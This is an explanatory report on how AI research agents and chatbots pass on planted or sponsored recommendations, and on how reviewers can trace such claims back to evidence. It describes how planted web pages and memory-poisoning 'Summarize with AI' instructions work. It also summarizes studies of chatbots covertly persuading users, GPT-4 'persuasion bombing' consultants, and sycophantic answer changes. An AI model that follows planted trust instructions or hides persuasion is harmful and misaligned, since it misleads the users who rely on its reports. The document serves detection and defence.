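A separate test used up to three documents per task and varied when they appeared. The share of reports that adopted the false conclusion was 40.5% when the documents were in the first search results, 44.2% when they appeared midway, and 85.5% when they appeared just before the agent wrote its report. The 85.5% is comparable with the other two figures but not with the 54.7%, which comes from the test with one document.

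Zhu and colleagues think that an agent which meets a false claim early still has time to find evidence against it. This is plausible, although *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* cites a benchmark that found a preference for early evidence. A finished report rarely shows the order in which the agent read its sources. If the product displays the search history, the pages the agent opened last are a sensible place to start checking.

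Adoption also depended on a document's appearance. Documents styled as papers led to adoption in 61.0% of reports, compared with 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for forum posts. Attributing a paper to a low-standing institution instead of a high-standing one reduced the rate from 61.0% to 46.2%. Position in the search results made little difference, as the rate was 66.2% at the top of the list and 64.5% at the bottom. A page on the supplement maker's website that looks like a study may therefore influence an agent more than a comment on Reddit.

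The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research. They could not alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local sources and left its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, but only 8% when the institutions had low standing. Gemini may treat material supplied by the user differently from web pages it finds, so these rates don't transfer directly to ordinary use.

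They then tried two defences on DeerFlow, where 60% to 76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model.

- An instruction at the start told the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent sources supported it. The rates fell to between 37% and 57%.
- A second agent checked the finished report claim by claim and corrected it. The rates fell to between 20% and 58%.

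Using both defences gave rates between 15% and 62%, and for one model the combination did worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same results as the original agent, including the planted documents, so it could find the false claim again and accept it. A human reviewer who repeats the agent's search can make the same mistake.

The models running the agents had all flagged these documents as misleading when the researchers asked them to verify each one separately. This suggests that an agent can accept a misleading page during a long task even when its model could have found the fault in a separate check. It does not show that the models would catch every false page, because the researchers kept only documents that the models had flagged.

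### Instructions in an assistant's memory

Promotional material can also enter through the user's account. Many AI assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation to use in later ones. An instruction that a company gets into this memory can influence answers weeks later.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were attempting this and named it AI recommendation poisoning. The companies usually did it through a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. Clicking the button opens an AI assistant with a request, written by the company, to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

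Over 60 days, the researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 such requests from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. One financial blog asked to be the "go-to source" on cryptocurrency and finance, and a health service asked the assistant to remember it as a source of expertise.

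Microsoft did not measure how many of these attempts succeeded. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that its researchers could not reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. The true number of such requests is probably higher than 50, because the researchers looked only at email and many of the buttons are on websites. But Microsoft sells security software that searches for these links, so there is reason for some caution about its view that the practice is already widespread.

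If an agent followed an instruction to trust a company's website, a reader would have trouble telling from the report alone. The citations might all be real and support their claims, even if the agent chose that company's pages over better ones. Many of the websites promoted this way have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust what the public writes there.

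The evidence is in the user's stored memories, which most assistants let the user view. A colleague who receives only the report cannot see them. She could ask the same question from her own account and compare the answers, but a difference would prove little, because research agents often answer the same question differently.

### Advertising inside AI products

Open advertising in AI assistants expanded quickly in 2026. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

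According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free and Go plans, but not on Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise or Edu. They appear below the answer with a label. OpenAI states that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the answers, though this is the company's own account. A doctor or lawyer whose employer pays for a Business or Enterprise account should see no ads.

The help page does not say whether ads can appear beside a deep research report. It does warn that free users who turn off ads may lose access to some tools, including deep research. Free users who want these reports may therefore have to accept ads elsewhere in the product.

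OpenAI has also relaxed its rules on who may advertise. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* reported that it initially excluded companies in health and financial services. By October, some of them could advertise if they met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI still keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, but it is unclear whether a doctor's question about a patient's migraine would count. The help page lists no similar exclusion for investing, so the investor might see an ad for a financial product below an answer about payment companies.

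In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with selected US advertisers. A user who clicks an ad can chat with an agent that the advertiser sponsors. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that these agents will carry a clear label and stay separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's original chat.

Google is moving ads closer to its AI-generated answers. It has tested ads in AI Mode, its conversational search product, since May 2025. *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google announced an expansion to ten more countries, including Australia, Canada and India, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom to follow by the end of the year. Google also plans to place sponsored recommendations within AI-generated answers, according to Business Today's *Google's Search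 growth slips to 12%*. Readers could then no longer recognise an ad by its position below the text and would have to rely on its label, which may be lost when someone pastes the answer into a memo.

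## What an oddly specific or promotional recommendation tells a reviewer

Once someone has pasted a recommendation into a memo, a colleague may have only its wording to judge it by. Some recommendations look wrong at once because they name an obscure brand or read like an advertisement. This impression is useful, but readers differ in what strikes them as odd, so reviewers are more likely to agree if they look for defined signs. Each of these signs can also have an innocent explanation.

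| Warning sign | When to count it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Named product | The user asked about a type of treatment or investment, and the report recommends one brand, company or asset | Researchers may have tested only one product, or only one may be on sale |
| Single source | If the reviewer crosses out one source and its copies, nothing in the report supports the name | The source may be a recent trial or judgment that few people have written about |
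| Sales language | The report praises the product in words that no cited finding backs up, such as "trusted" or "leading" | The model may use the same tone for every option |
| Missing drawbacks or alternatives | The report gives no risk, cost or limit for the product, or no other option | The user may have asked only about benefits or only about this product |
| Perfect match | One source meets every condition in the question, including the minor ones | The right answer is often specific, and a good search should find it |

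A reviewer needs the user's original question to judge some of these signs, especially the named product and the perfect match.

The migraine recommendation shows at least two warning signs. It names a brand although the doctor asked about options in general, and it rests on one link. The report covers the usual treatments first, so it doesn't leave out alternatives. The exact daily dose isn't a warning sign either, since honest advice on a supplement would include one. The litigator's appeal decision is a perfect match, but litigators look for exactly such decisions. It is unlikely that someone planted the decision, so any fault is probably the agent's own.

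Honest recommendations can look odd too. Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*, the web page of an ad-detection competition, includes an answer to a user who wants a cheap cold brew coffee maker. The answer lists three machines, followed by an ad that calls a tea company's bottle "perfect" for taking drinks along. One of the three machines is mainly a drip coffee maker, which seems almost as strange a choice, but it was in the search engine's original answer.

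### Suspicion as a diagnostic test

A positive result for a rare disease is often a false alarm, and the same reasoning applies to warning signs in recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of recommendations are planted, and that warning signs lead a reviewer to flag 50% of the planted recommendations and 10% of the honest ones. Nobody knows the real percentages.

Out of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are planted and the reviewer flags 50 of them. The other 9,900 are honest and the reviewer flags 990. The chance that a flagged recommendation is planted is therefore

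50 / (50 + 990) = 4.8%.

A flagged recommendation is almost five times as likely to have been planted as the average one, but about 19 in 20 flagged recommendations were not planted. The reviewer also misses the other 50 planted ones. A recommendation that nobody planted may still be wrong for another reason, so a check that finds no promotion isn't necessarily wasted.

The result depends heavily on how common planting is. If 10% of recommendations were planted, 36% of the flagged ones would be planted. Planting is probably more common in recommendations about new tokens and poorly studied supplements than in those about the meaning of a statute. The same sign should therefore worry the investor more than the litigator.

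Three signs often have a common cause, so together they may not be much stronger evidence than one. If a report takes a product from one short forum comment, even an honest one, it will have a single source for the product and will probably mention no drawbacks, simply because the comment was short.

### Whether readers notice advertising

The closest evidence on how often people spot promotion comes from experiments with chatbots. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Without telling participants, they designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

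Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
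| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot tried to persuade people openly, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but those who did were right about 80.1% of the books they named. When it hid its intent, 14.6% noticed. Since most people missed the bias entirely, a reviewer who deliberately looks for signs may do better. But even with a warning and labels, the score reached only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

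The experiment differs from source review in important ways. Participants were choosing a free ebook, so little was at stake, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books on the web, the most obvious check for a reviewer to make. Every group also saw promoted books, so the study doesn't provide a false alarm rate, which is 10% in the worked example.

With open persuasion, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books far more often than for other books (a gap of 96 percentage points), and their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. They also undersold the alternatives by adding caveats or warnings more often (by 55 points) and describing them flatly more often (by 42 points). Caveats about the alternatives had the strongest statistical link with people choosing a sponsored book, followed by flat descriptions. This is only a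 correlation, because the researchers did not control which tactics the chatbots used.

A reviewer should therefore read what the report says about the other options as well as its praise for the recommended one. A full paragraph on the recommended product and only a line with a warning on each rival is a fairly concrete sign of bias. The sign is much weaker when the model hides its intent, a condition in which the gap in length fell to 29 words and the gap in flat descriptions to 8 points. It may also be absent when the promotion comes from a planted page, because the agent then has no instruction to criticize the alternatives.

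An older experiment found a similar gap between seeing a brand and recognising an ad. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or writing a cover letter. One group saw no ads, another saw ads within the answers, and a third saw the same kind of ads with a "Sponsored" link. In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it.

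Participants also rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A typical conversation contained about eight product mentions, so people may well miss a single mention in a long report more often. One participant saw a familiar learning website in an answer and took it as a trustworthy suggestion. A familiar name can probably escape suspicion in a report too, even though a well-known company can pay for promotion as easily as an obscure one.

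### Automatic detection

Software might be better at spotting ads, since it can check every sentence in the same way. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that Touché ran to find ads in AI answers. The organisers collected answers from four AI search engines and used language models to insert ads for real products into some of them. The test set contained 6,748 answers, of which 2,055 had ads. Four teams submitted 12 detectors.

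The best detector found 76% of the ads, and 79% of the answers it flagged contained one. Three others found fewer than half of the ads, though 94% to 99% of the answers they flagged contained one. One detector used Llama 3.1, a general language model, with a few examples to guide it, and flagged two of the 6,748 answers. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer who asks a chatbot whether a report contains advertising should not rely on a "no".

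These figures also make the detectors look better than they should, because about 30% of the test answers contained ads. If the share were 1%, as in the worked example, and the error rates stayed the same, only about 8% of the best detector's flags would be correct. For one of the more cautious detectors, about 57% would be correct, but it missed 53% of the ads.

A detector's performance depends on whether it was trained on similar ads. The teams developed their detectors mainly on an older collection. The organisers trained one of their own on ads made in the same way as the test ads, and it found 98% of them. They also examined its errors on answers that the teams had written to hide ads. Bold text, the word "consider" and very positive wording caused false alarms. The detector tended to miss ads for products that were nearly identical to the subject of the question, such as an ad for a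 PlayStation 4 console in an answer about playing online games on one.

In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors work when advertisers change their style. They trained seven detectors on the newer collection, then had language models write new versions of 1,904 test ads that were either overt or covert and appealed to emotion or reason. A covert, rational ad might mention a product as one option among several and give its price or battery life.

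Covert ads were harder to detect than overt ones in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. A small detector that classifies sentences found 93% of ads like those in its training data, but 59% of covert, rational ads written by newer language models. For a simpler detector that can run on an ordinary computer, the share fell from 91% to 43%. The best detector, which classifies individual words, still found 99% of the covert, rational ads by newer models and raised few false alarms.

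That result is impressive, and software may eventually become quite good at detecting ads. However, Heineking and colleagues tested ads that a model had inserted into a finished answer. In a research report, the agent may rewrite a promotional claim and combine it with other sources, and it is unclear whether the detector would still recognise it. Covert, rational ads also look much like ordinary professional advice. A good advertisement can mention several options and give figures for each, just as a report for an investor should.

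### Detecting and blocking planted text

Zhang and colleagues, who added praise for invented products to the search results of research agents, also tested ways to detect that text. One common filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It works against some earlier attacks, whose planted text was garbled. The researchers used three versions of this measure to compare 300 ordinary snippets from user-generated pages with 300 snippets of the same length that contained planted text.

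The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a measure correctly tells a randomly chosen planted snippet from a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1. The three versions scored 0.615, 0.650 and 0.675, so even the best would get about a third of such pairs wrong. The planted text was also more fluent than ordinary posts, so the usual filter, which removes strange text, would tend to discard real users' comments and keep the planted ones. For the same reason, a reviewer shouldn't treat polished prose as a good sign.

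The researchers then compared each altered report with a clean report on the same question. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity was between 0.86 and 0.89, depending on the agent. Clean reports on different questions within the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such comparisons cannot expose an altered report.

This baseline is rather weak, because reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been fairer. But the conclusion is probably right, since one added recommendation hardly changes the overall meaning of a long report.

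Another defence is to block the agent from pages that the public can edit. When the researchers blocked eight such sites for one agent, Co-STORM, it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, because it did not search for replacements. A judge model's average score for the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

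Blocking therefore seems to do little harm to reports, but Zhang and colleagues distrust both measures. They argue that the quality score mainly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and that the diversity measure partly misses what is distinctive about user posts, such as first-person experience. Their objection is reasonable, because a report on cancelling an internet subscription could lose the only accounts from people who had tried it and still read just as well. But it also means the paper's claim that blocking "degrades the quality" of reports rests more on argument than on measurement. Blocking also does nothing about promotional claims on a company's own website.

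No one looked up the recommended names in these tests, and the products were all invented. Someone who searched for the invented restaurant in Austin would probably find no address, menu or reviews, and would quickly become suspicious. A real supplement with a large marketing budget is harder to expose, because the same search would return an official website, shops, customer reviews and articles that repeat the manufacturer's claims. The Cornell results may therefore make invented products look harder to catch than they are, and they don't show how well a person would judge a real one.

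### Pages written to fit one question

A page that meets every condition in a question may give the right answer, or someone may have written it to meet those conditions. *Poisoning the Well*, a blog post by the software company Salesforce, which promotes its own safeguards for AI agents, describes a test of such written-to-match pages. The researchers used 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions list several conditions that the answer must meet and normally require several searches. They chose a false answer to each question and had a language model write pages supporting it.

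In one version, a single tailored page met all the conditions in the question. In the other, three more general pages each supported one fact from the question. The researchers placed the pages among more than 100,000 ordinary documents and ran two agents that used open models. The larger agent gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions with the tailored pages and 18.5% with the general ones. Its accuracy fell from 21.9% without planted pages to 9.0% with the tailored ones. When the researchers put a tailored page directly into the search results, about 80% of the answers were the planted ones.

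One tailored page was only slightly more effective than three general ones. A reviewer who looks only for perfect matches will therefore miss pages with a broader target. The success rates may be somewhat too high, because the false answers were mistakes that other models had already made on these questions, and the agents might have given some of them anyway.

A page that perfectly matches a question is more suspicious when few honest pages would match it. The benchmark's questions combine facts that seldom appear together on one page, so a page that contains them all is unusual. A question about migraine treatment without prescription drugs is much more common, and many honest pages address it. For questions like this, checking whether the page contradicts itself may be more informative. Salesforce gives the example of a planted page that says Google bought Instagram but credits Instagram's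 growth to Facebook's strategy, a contradiction that a careful reader would probably notice.

The agents also ran fewer searches and reported higher confidence after finding a planted page, even though they often found nothing to support it. So a confident tone in the report should not reassure a reviewer who has noticed a warning sign.

### Checking only what looks suspicious

A busy reviewer may want to check only the recommendations that show warning signs. In the worked example, that means checking 1,040 of the 10,000 recommendations. This is a good use of time, since the reviewer could find half of the planted recommendations with about a tenth of the work.

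But the other half of the planted recommendations would go unchecked. They make up 50 of the 8,960 recommendations without a flag, so the lack of a flag lowers the risk that a recommendation is planted only from 1% to 0.56%. The reduction would be even smaller if reviewers noticed promotion as rarely as the ebook readers did. Advertisers also have good reason to avoid any sign that reviewers learn to recognise.

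Many of the agent's own mistakes also show none of these signs. A wrong dose for a standard drug, or a case that a higher court has since reversed, can appear in a sober and balanced report. Ordinary-looking recommendations therefore need checking too, though suspicious ones deserve a closer check.

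## Tracing a recommendation back to its evidence

To check a recommendation, a reviewer traces its evidence back to the original measurement or, in law, to the text of the rule. Professional fact-checkers work in much the same way. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) divides their routine into five parts: choosing a claim, gathering evidence, criticising the sources, judging whether the claim is true and explaining the judgment. The procedure below adapts that routine to a finished report.

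1. Isolate the claim that drives the decision. A report may contain dozens of claims, and nobody has time to trace them all. The one to trace is the claim that would change the decision if it were false. This step can miss an assumption that the report never states, such as that the patient takes no other medicines.
2. Open the source and find the passage. This catches invented references, altered numbers and dropped qualifications. It doesn't show whether the page deserves belief.
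3. Ask who wrote the page, who paid for it and who can edit it. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and anyone can post in a forum. Guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission stresses disclosure of commercial relationships that affect how people read a recommendation, so an honest page should carry a notice. A dishonest one may not. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* points to a further gap, which is that an AI vendor's own commercial policies could change which products its assistant names (*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026)). No web page would reveal that.
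4. Confirm in an official register that the named thing exists. Each profession has its own registers, and a search usually takes a few minutes. It exposes invented products, companies and cases, but an entry proves only existence. Financial fraudsters often pose as a real and trustworthy firm, as Schlichtkrull notes, so the reviewer should take the firm's contact details from the register and not from the report.
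5. Find an independent source. One study or one author can be wrong, and a second source that did its own work may show it. The difficulty is telling a second source from a copy of the first.
6. Search for omitted alternatives and contrary evidence. The search should leave out the brand name and include terms such as "no effect" or "overruled". It will not find a failed trial that nobody published.
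7. Inspect the assistant's stored memory. Microsoft advises users to delete entries they do not remember creating and to clear the memory periodically. The most aggressive instructions it found tried to store a whole sales pitch. A clean memory today doesn't prove that it was clean when the agent wrote the report.
8. Record what was checked. The note should give the claim, the passage, the date, the searches tried and anything left unresolved, with a saved copy of the page in case it changes. A colleague can then repeat the work or continue it. The note cannot show what the searches failed to find.

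### The supplement, step by step

In this invented example, the doctor's report recommends two capsules a day of a branded supplement for migraine. The report covers the price, the dose and a theory of how the ingredient works, but whether she will offer it to her patient depends only on the claim that it cuts monthly migraine days by a third.

The link opens a health blog that gives the one-third figure in almost the same words, so the citation is real and supports the claim. If the doctor stopped here, the recommendation would pass the check.

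The blogger earns a commission on sales, according to a notice at the bottom of the blog. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make the figure wrong. A product database confirms that the brand is on sale and that each capsule contains 100 mg of the active ingredient.

She then looks for an independent source. The report cites three more pages for the same figure: a pharmacy's website, a magazine article and a forum post. The blog credits the manufacturer, the pharmacy and the magazine repeat a sentence from the manufacturer's press release, and the forum post links to the magazine. So all four citations trace back to the manufacturer. The press release names a trial, which she reads next.

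The trial doesn't support the recommendation. Patients who took the supplement went from nine migraine days a month to six, the advertised reduction of a third, but patients who took a placebo went from nine to seven. The supplement's advantage over the placebo was therefore only one day a month, and with 30 patients in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The supplement group also took 400 mg a day, twice the dose in the report.

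The doctor searches for the ingredient without the brand name and finds a larger trial, missing from the report, that showed no difference from placebo. The assistant's memory contains nothing about the brand. She notes the claim, both trials and her search terms, and decides not to recommend the supplement. It may still help some people, but the report contains no good evidence that it does.

The manufacturer left out the placebo group, and everyone else, including the agent, copied the number accurately, so the error arose without anyone planting it.

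### What the report leaves out

The doctor's second search mattered because an agent can reason correctly from incomplete evidence. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an example with a shopping assistant. The assistant asks the customer only about a feature on which one product excels. The customer answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from the answer, but another product would have suited the customer better on a feature the assistant never asked about. A reviewer who checks only the stated reasoning will find no error in it.

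One remedy is to ask for a comparison before asking for a recommendation. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on twelve language models playing a travel-booking assistant. The models' prompts included hidden instructions that listed certain airlines as sponsors. Each model was given two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700.

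The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%. For the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, it fell from 53.0% to zero.

These results are striking for a request of about thirty tokens (a sentence or two), but the task was easy. The model already had the cheaper flight among its options, and price made it the obvious choice. A research agent's table, by contrast, will omit any treatment the agent never found and repeat any figures it took from a planted page. The sponsorship also came from the assistant's operator, not from the web.

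A reviewer can draw up a table from a finished report, with a row for each option and columns for benefit, harm, cost and the quality of the evidence. Empty cells show what the report leaves out. If the row for a supplement is full and the rows for standard treatments are half empty, she knows to search next for the missing information on those treatments. If the report omits an option entirely, she has to add the row from her own knowledge or from a guideline.

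### Testing independence

To test whether two pages are independent, a reviewer can ask whether an error in the first would also appear in the second. A magazine that reprints a press release would repeat its errors, but a laboratory that ran its own trial might get a different result. In practice, the reviewer traces the sources each page cites and looks for shared phrases, shared mistakes and oddly exact figures repeated in the same form.

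Many pages can be wrong together if they take their answer from the same source, so going by the majority is no substitute for tracing a recommendation back to its evidence. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) works out when the majority is unreliable, using a question with two possible answers and a large number of papers about it. A share *s* of the papers adopts the answer of a single AI, so they are all right or all wrong. The other papers are independent, and each is right with probability *q*, which is more than one half. A summary reports the majority answer.

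If the AI is right, the majority is right too. If the AI is wrong, the only correct papers are the independent ones that reached the right answer, and they make up *q*(1 − *s*) of the total. They form a majority only if *q*(1 − *s*) is greater than 1/2, which means

*s* < 1 − 1/(2*q*).

The limit is 37.5% when independent papers are right 80% of the time, and 16.7% when they are right 60% of the time. Above the limit, the summary is right exactly as often as the AI, however many papers it covers.

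The algebra would be the same if the copied source were a manufacturer's press release. It also shows that the copies can decide the result without being a majority, because some of the independent papers will be wrong too.

Kuhle's limit applies to a very large literature. In a small one, copies of a false claim can make a correct majority much less likely even when their share is below the limit. On the same assumptions, ten independent pages that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 97% of the time. If three of the ten copy a false claim instead, a share of 30% and so below the limit, the figure drops to about 58%.

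Some of Kuhle's extensions are more encouraging. If the AI-written papers repeat the AI's answer only half the time and otherwise give their own, the limit doubles to 75%. A summary can also give copies less weight. If 60% of papers are copies and *q* is 80%, the summary stays reliable as long as each copy counts for less than 0.4 of an independent paper. The simplest way for a reviewer to apply this is to count all pages with one origin as a single source.

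Another extension is more worrying for research agents, because they choose which papers to include. Suppose an AI screens the papers and accepts all those that agree with it. If *q* is 80% and the AI accepts fewer than a quarter of the papers that disagree, the summary repeats the AI's answer even if no paper copied it. The model is theoretical and uses no data, and real summaries do more than count votes. But it gives a good reason to look for sources the agent may have discarded.

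Running the agent a second time is a weak test for similar reasons. Zhang and colleagues found that agents retrieved the same few editable pages for many rewordings of a question, so a second run may well read the same altered page. Even without a planted page, *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of short factual questions, found that asking again did not correct wrong answers. The reviewer learns that the recommendation is unstable if the two runs disagree, but she learns little if they agree.

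An agent from another company is a somewhat better check, but its mistakes may not be independent either. Kuhle cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

### Asking the assistant to justify itself

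Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references. The answer may help show whether the recommendation is based on evidence or on a planted instruction.

Asking the assistant to explain a recommendation and name its sources takes very little effort and sometimes works. If the assistant can't name a source for the one-third figure, or names only the manufacturer's website, the doctor has found a gap in the evidence. But Microsoft doesn't report how often asking exposes a planted instruction. The assistant also writes its explanation afterward rather than retrieving a record of its search, so it may cite a reference that played no part in the original answer. The reviewer has to check that reference like any other.

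A study of management consultants suggests that the conversation itself can mislead. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate the output of GPT-4. Their task was to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies. (The abstract of a Harvard Business Review article by Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. The smaller figure may count only those who tried to validate the output.)

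When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and attempts at rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". *Validating LLM Output?*, their summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that the volume of data users hadn't asked for could overwhelm them and lead them to override their own judgment.

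There is good reason not to rely too heavily on this study. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The second objection matters because defending a reasonable choice is not a fault. Walsh describes the tactics in detail but doesn't say how often they changed a consultant's mind. The study also used a business case and involved no web research or planted material.

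Experiments with factual questions often find that models have the opposite problem and give up correct answers too easily. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, and that 15% to 34% changed when the user asserted something false.

When a model changes its answers after being challenged, the change is sometimes an improvement. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models on multiple-choice questions and let them reason before answering again. Qwen3-4B, one of the four, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. It had started with 66.0% correct, so for every 1,000 questions it corrected about 147 answers and got about 90 others wrong. When Lee cut the replies short, the gain disappeared.

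Lee also derives a break-even point. If a model, when challenged, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, the challenge raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B. A model with the same rates that started at 90% accuracy would become less accurate.

*Not One Belief* reported a less favourable result, with empty challenges leading models to abandon correct answers without correcting wrong ones. The length of the replies may explain the difference, or a model may be able to work out the answer to an exam question more easily than it can recall a forgotten fact. Neither experiment involved a long report with sources.

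So the doctor should not read much into whether the assistant stands by its recommendation or withdraws it. Asking "Are you sure?" tends to bring either an argument or an apology. She will learn more from a narrow question whose answer she can check elsewhere, such as which page gives the one-third figure and in which paragraph. Drawing on the consultants' study, Walsh similarly recommends checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral, academic replies.

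A reply full of facts deserves no extra trust either. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well 19 language models persuaded 76,977 people on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. The Decoder reports that the average accuracy was 77 out of 100 and that the most persuasive models did much worse. When told to pack in information, GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time. The study covered politics, but a doctor who asks for more evidence and receives ten new statistics similarly has ten more claims to check.

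### Automated fact-checking

If checking by hand takes too long, software might do some of it. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull argues that agents should fact-check what they read. An "attack by content" is a page that makes false or misleading claims but gives the agent no instructions, so filters that look for hidden commands will miss it.

His proposed checker would follow the same five steps as a human fact-checker. It first picks out the claims that matter, since checking everything would be slow and expensive. For each claim, it searches for outside evidence and collects information about the source's reliability. It then weighs both to decide whether to believe the claim, and must be able to report that the evidence is missing or contradictory. Finally, it explains the decision to the user, including why it trusted one source over another.

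Schlichtkrull tested whether such information would help, using 60 invented scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. In each scenario, a search had returned a misleading document, and a model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. Some trials added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The figures show how often models included the document.

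| Model | No help | With refutation | With source warning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 19 models | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |

Without help, the models passed along between 70% and 75% of the misleading documents in healthcare and finance, but more than 97% in law. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten healthcare documents and accepted all ten charity documents. With only ten scenarios per field, these differences are suggestive at best.

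The experiment shows that models can use good corrections when they receive them, but not that software can find those corrections, because Schlichtkrull supplied every refutation and source warning himself. He notes that the best fact-checking systems correctly judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. The test also included no honest documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and it is unclear how much useful material the warnings would lead models to reject. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better without help.

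A deeper problem is that the checker may read the same web as the agent. If the doctor's software searches for the supplement and migraine, it may find the blog, the pharmacy and the magazine all giving the one-third figure, and approve the claim. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that misleading pages on different sites often cluster together and that attackers can tamper with the evidence a checker relies on. Zhu and colleagues saw this happen when their checking agent searched results that still contained the planted documents. A checker built on the same model as the agent may also misread its sources in the same way. Walsh recommends that companies run "judge agents" to criticise the output of other AI systems, but these have the same problem unless they have other sources.

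A checker is more independent if it searches somewhere else. Schlichtkrull recommends databases of published fact-checks, such as Google's Fact Check Explorer, because misleading claims tend to recur. These databases would probably help with a famous health myth, but much less with a minor supplement or a token launched last month, which fact-checkers may not have examined. Official registers and collections of trials or judgments are better for those cases because promoters can't simply post in them.

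The source warnings in the experiment worked better than the refutations. This suggests that software may be more useful for finding out who owns a page and what they sell than for checking whether its claims are true. The reviewer can also usually confirm for herself who owns a page.

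## How the stakes decide what must be checked

A reviewer who cannot trace every claim in a report has to decide which ones to check. The decision depends on how likely a claim is to be wrong, how much damage it would do if it were wrong, and how much work it takes to check.

### Ignore, verify or trust

Kuhle, whose voting model appeared in the last section, also models whether a busy reader should ignore a single paper, verify it or trust it unchecked. This model was built for research papers and bases the chance that a paper is correct on its author's reputation, so it applies to claims in an AI report only by analogy.

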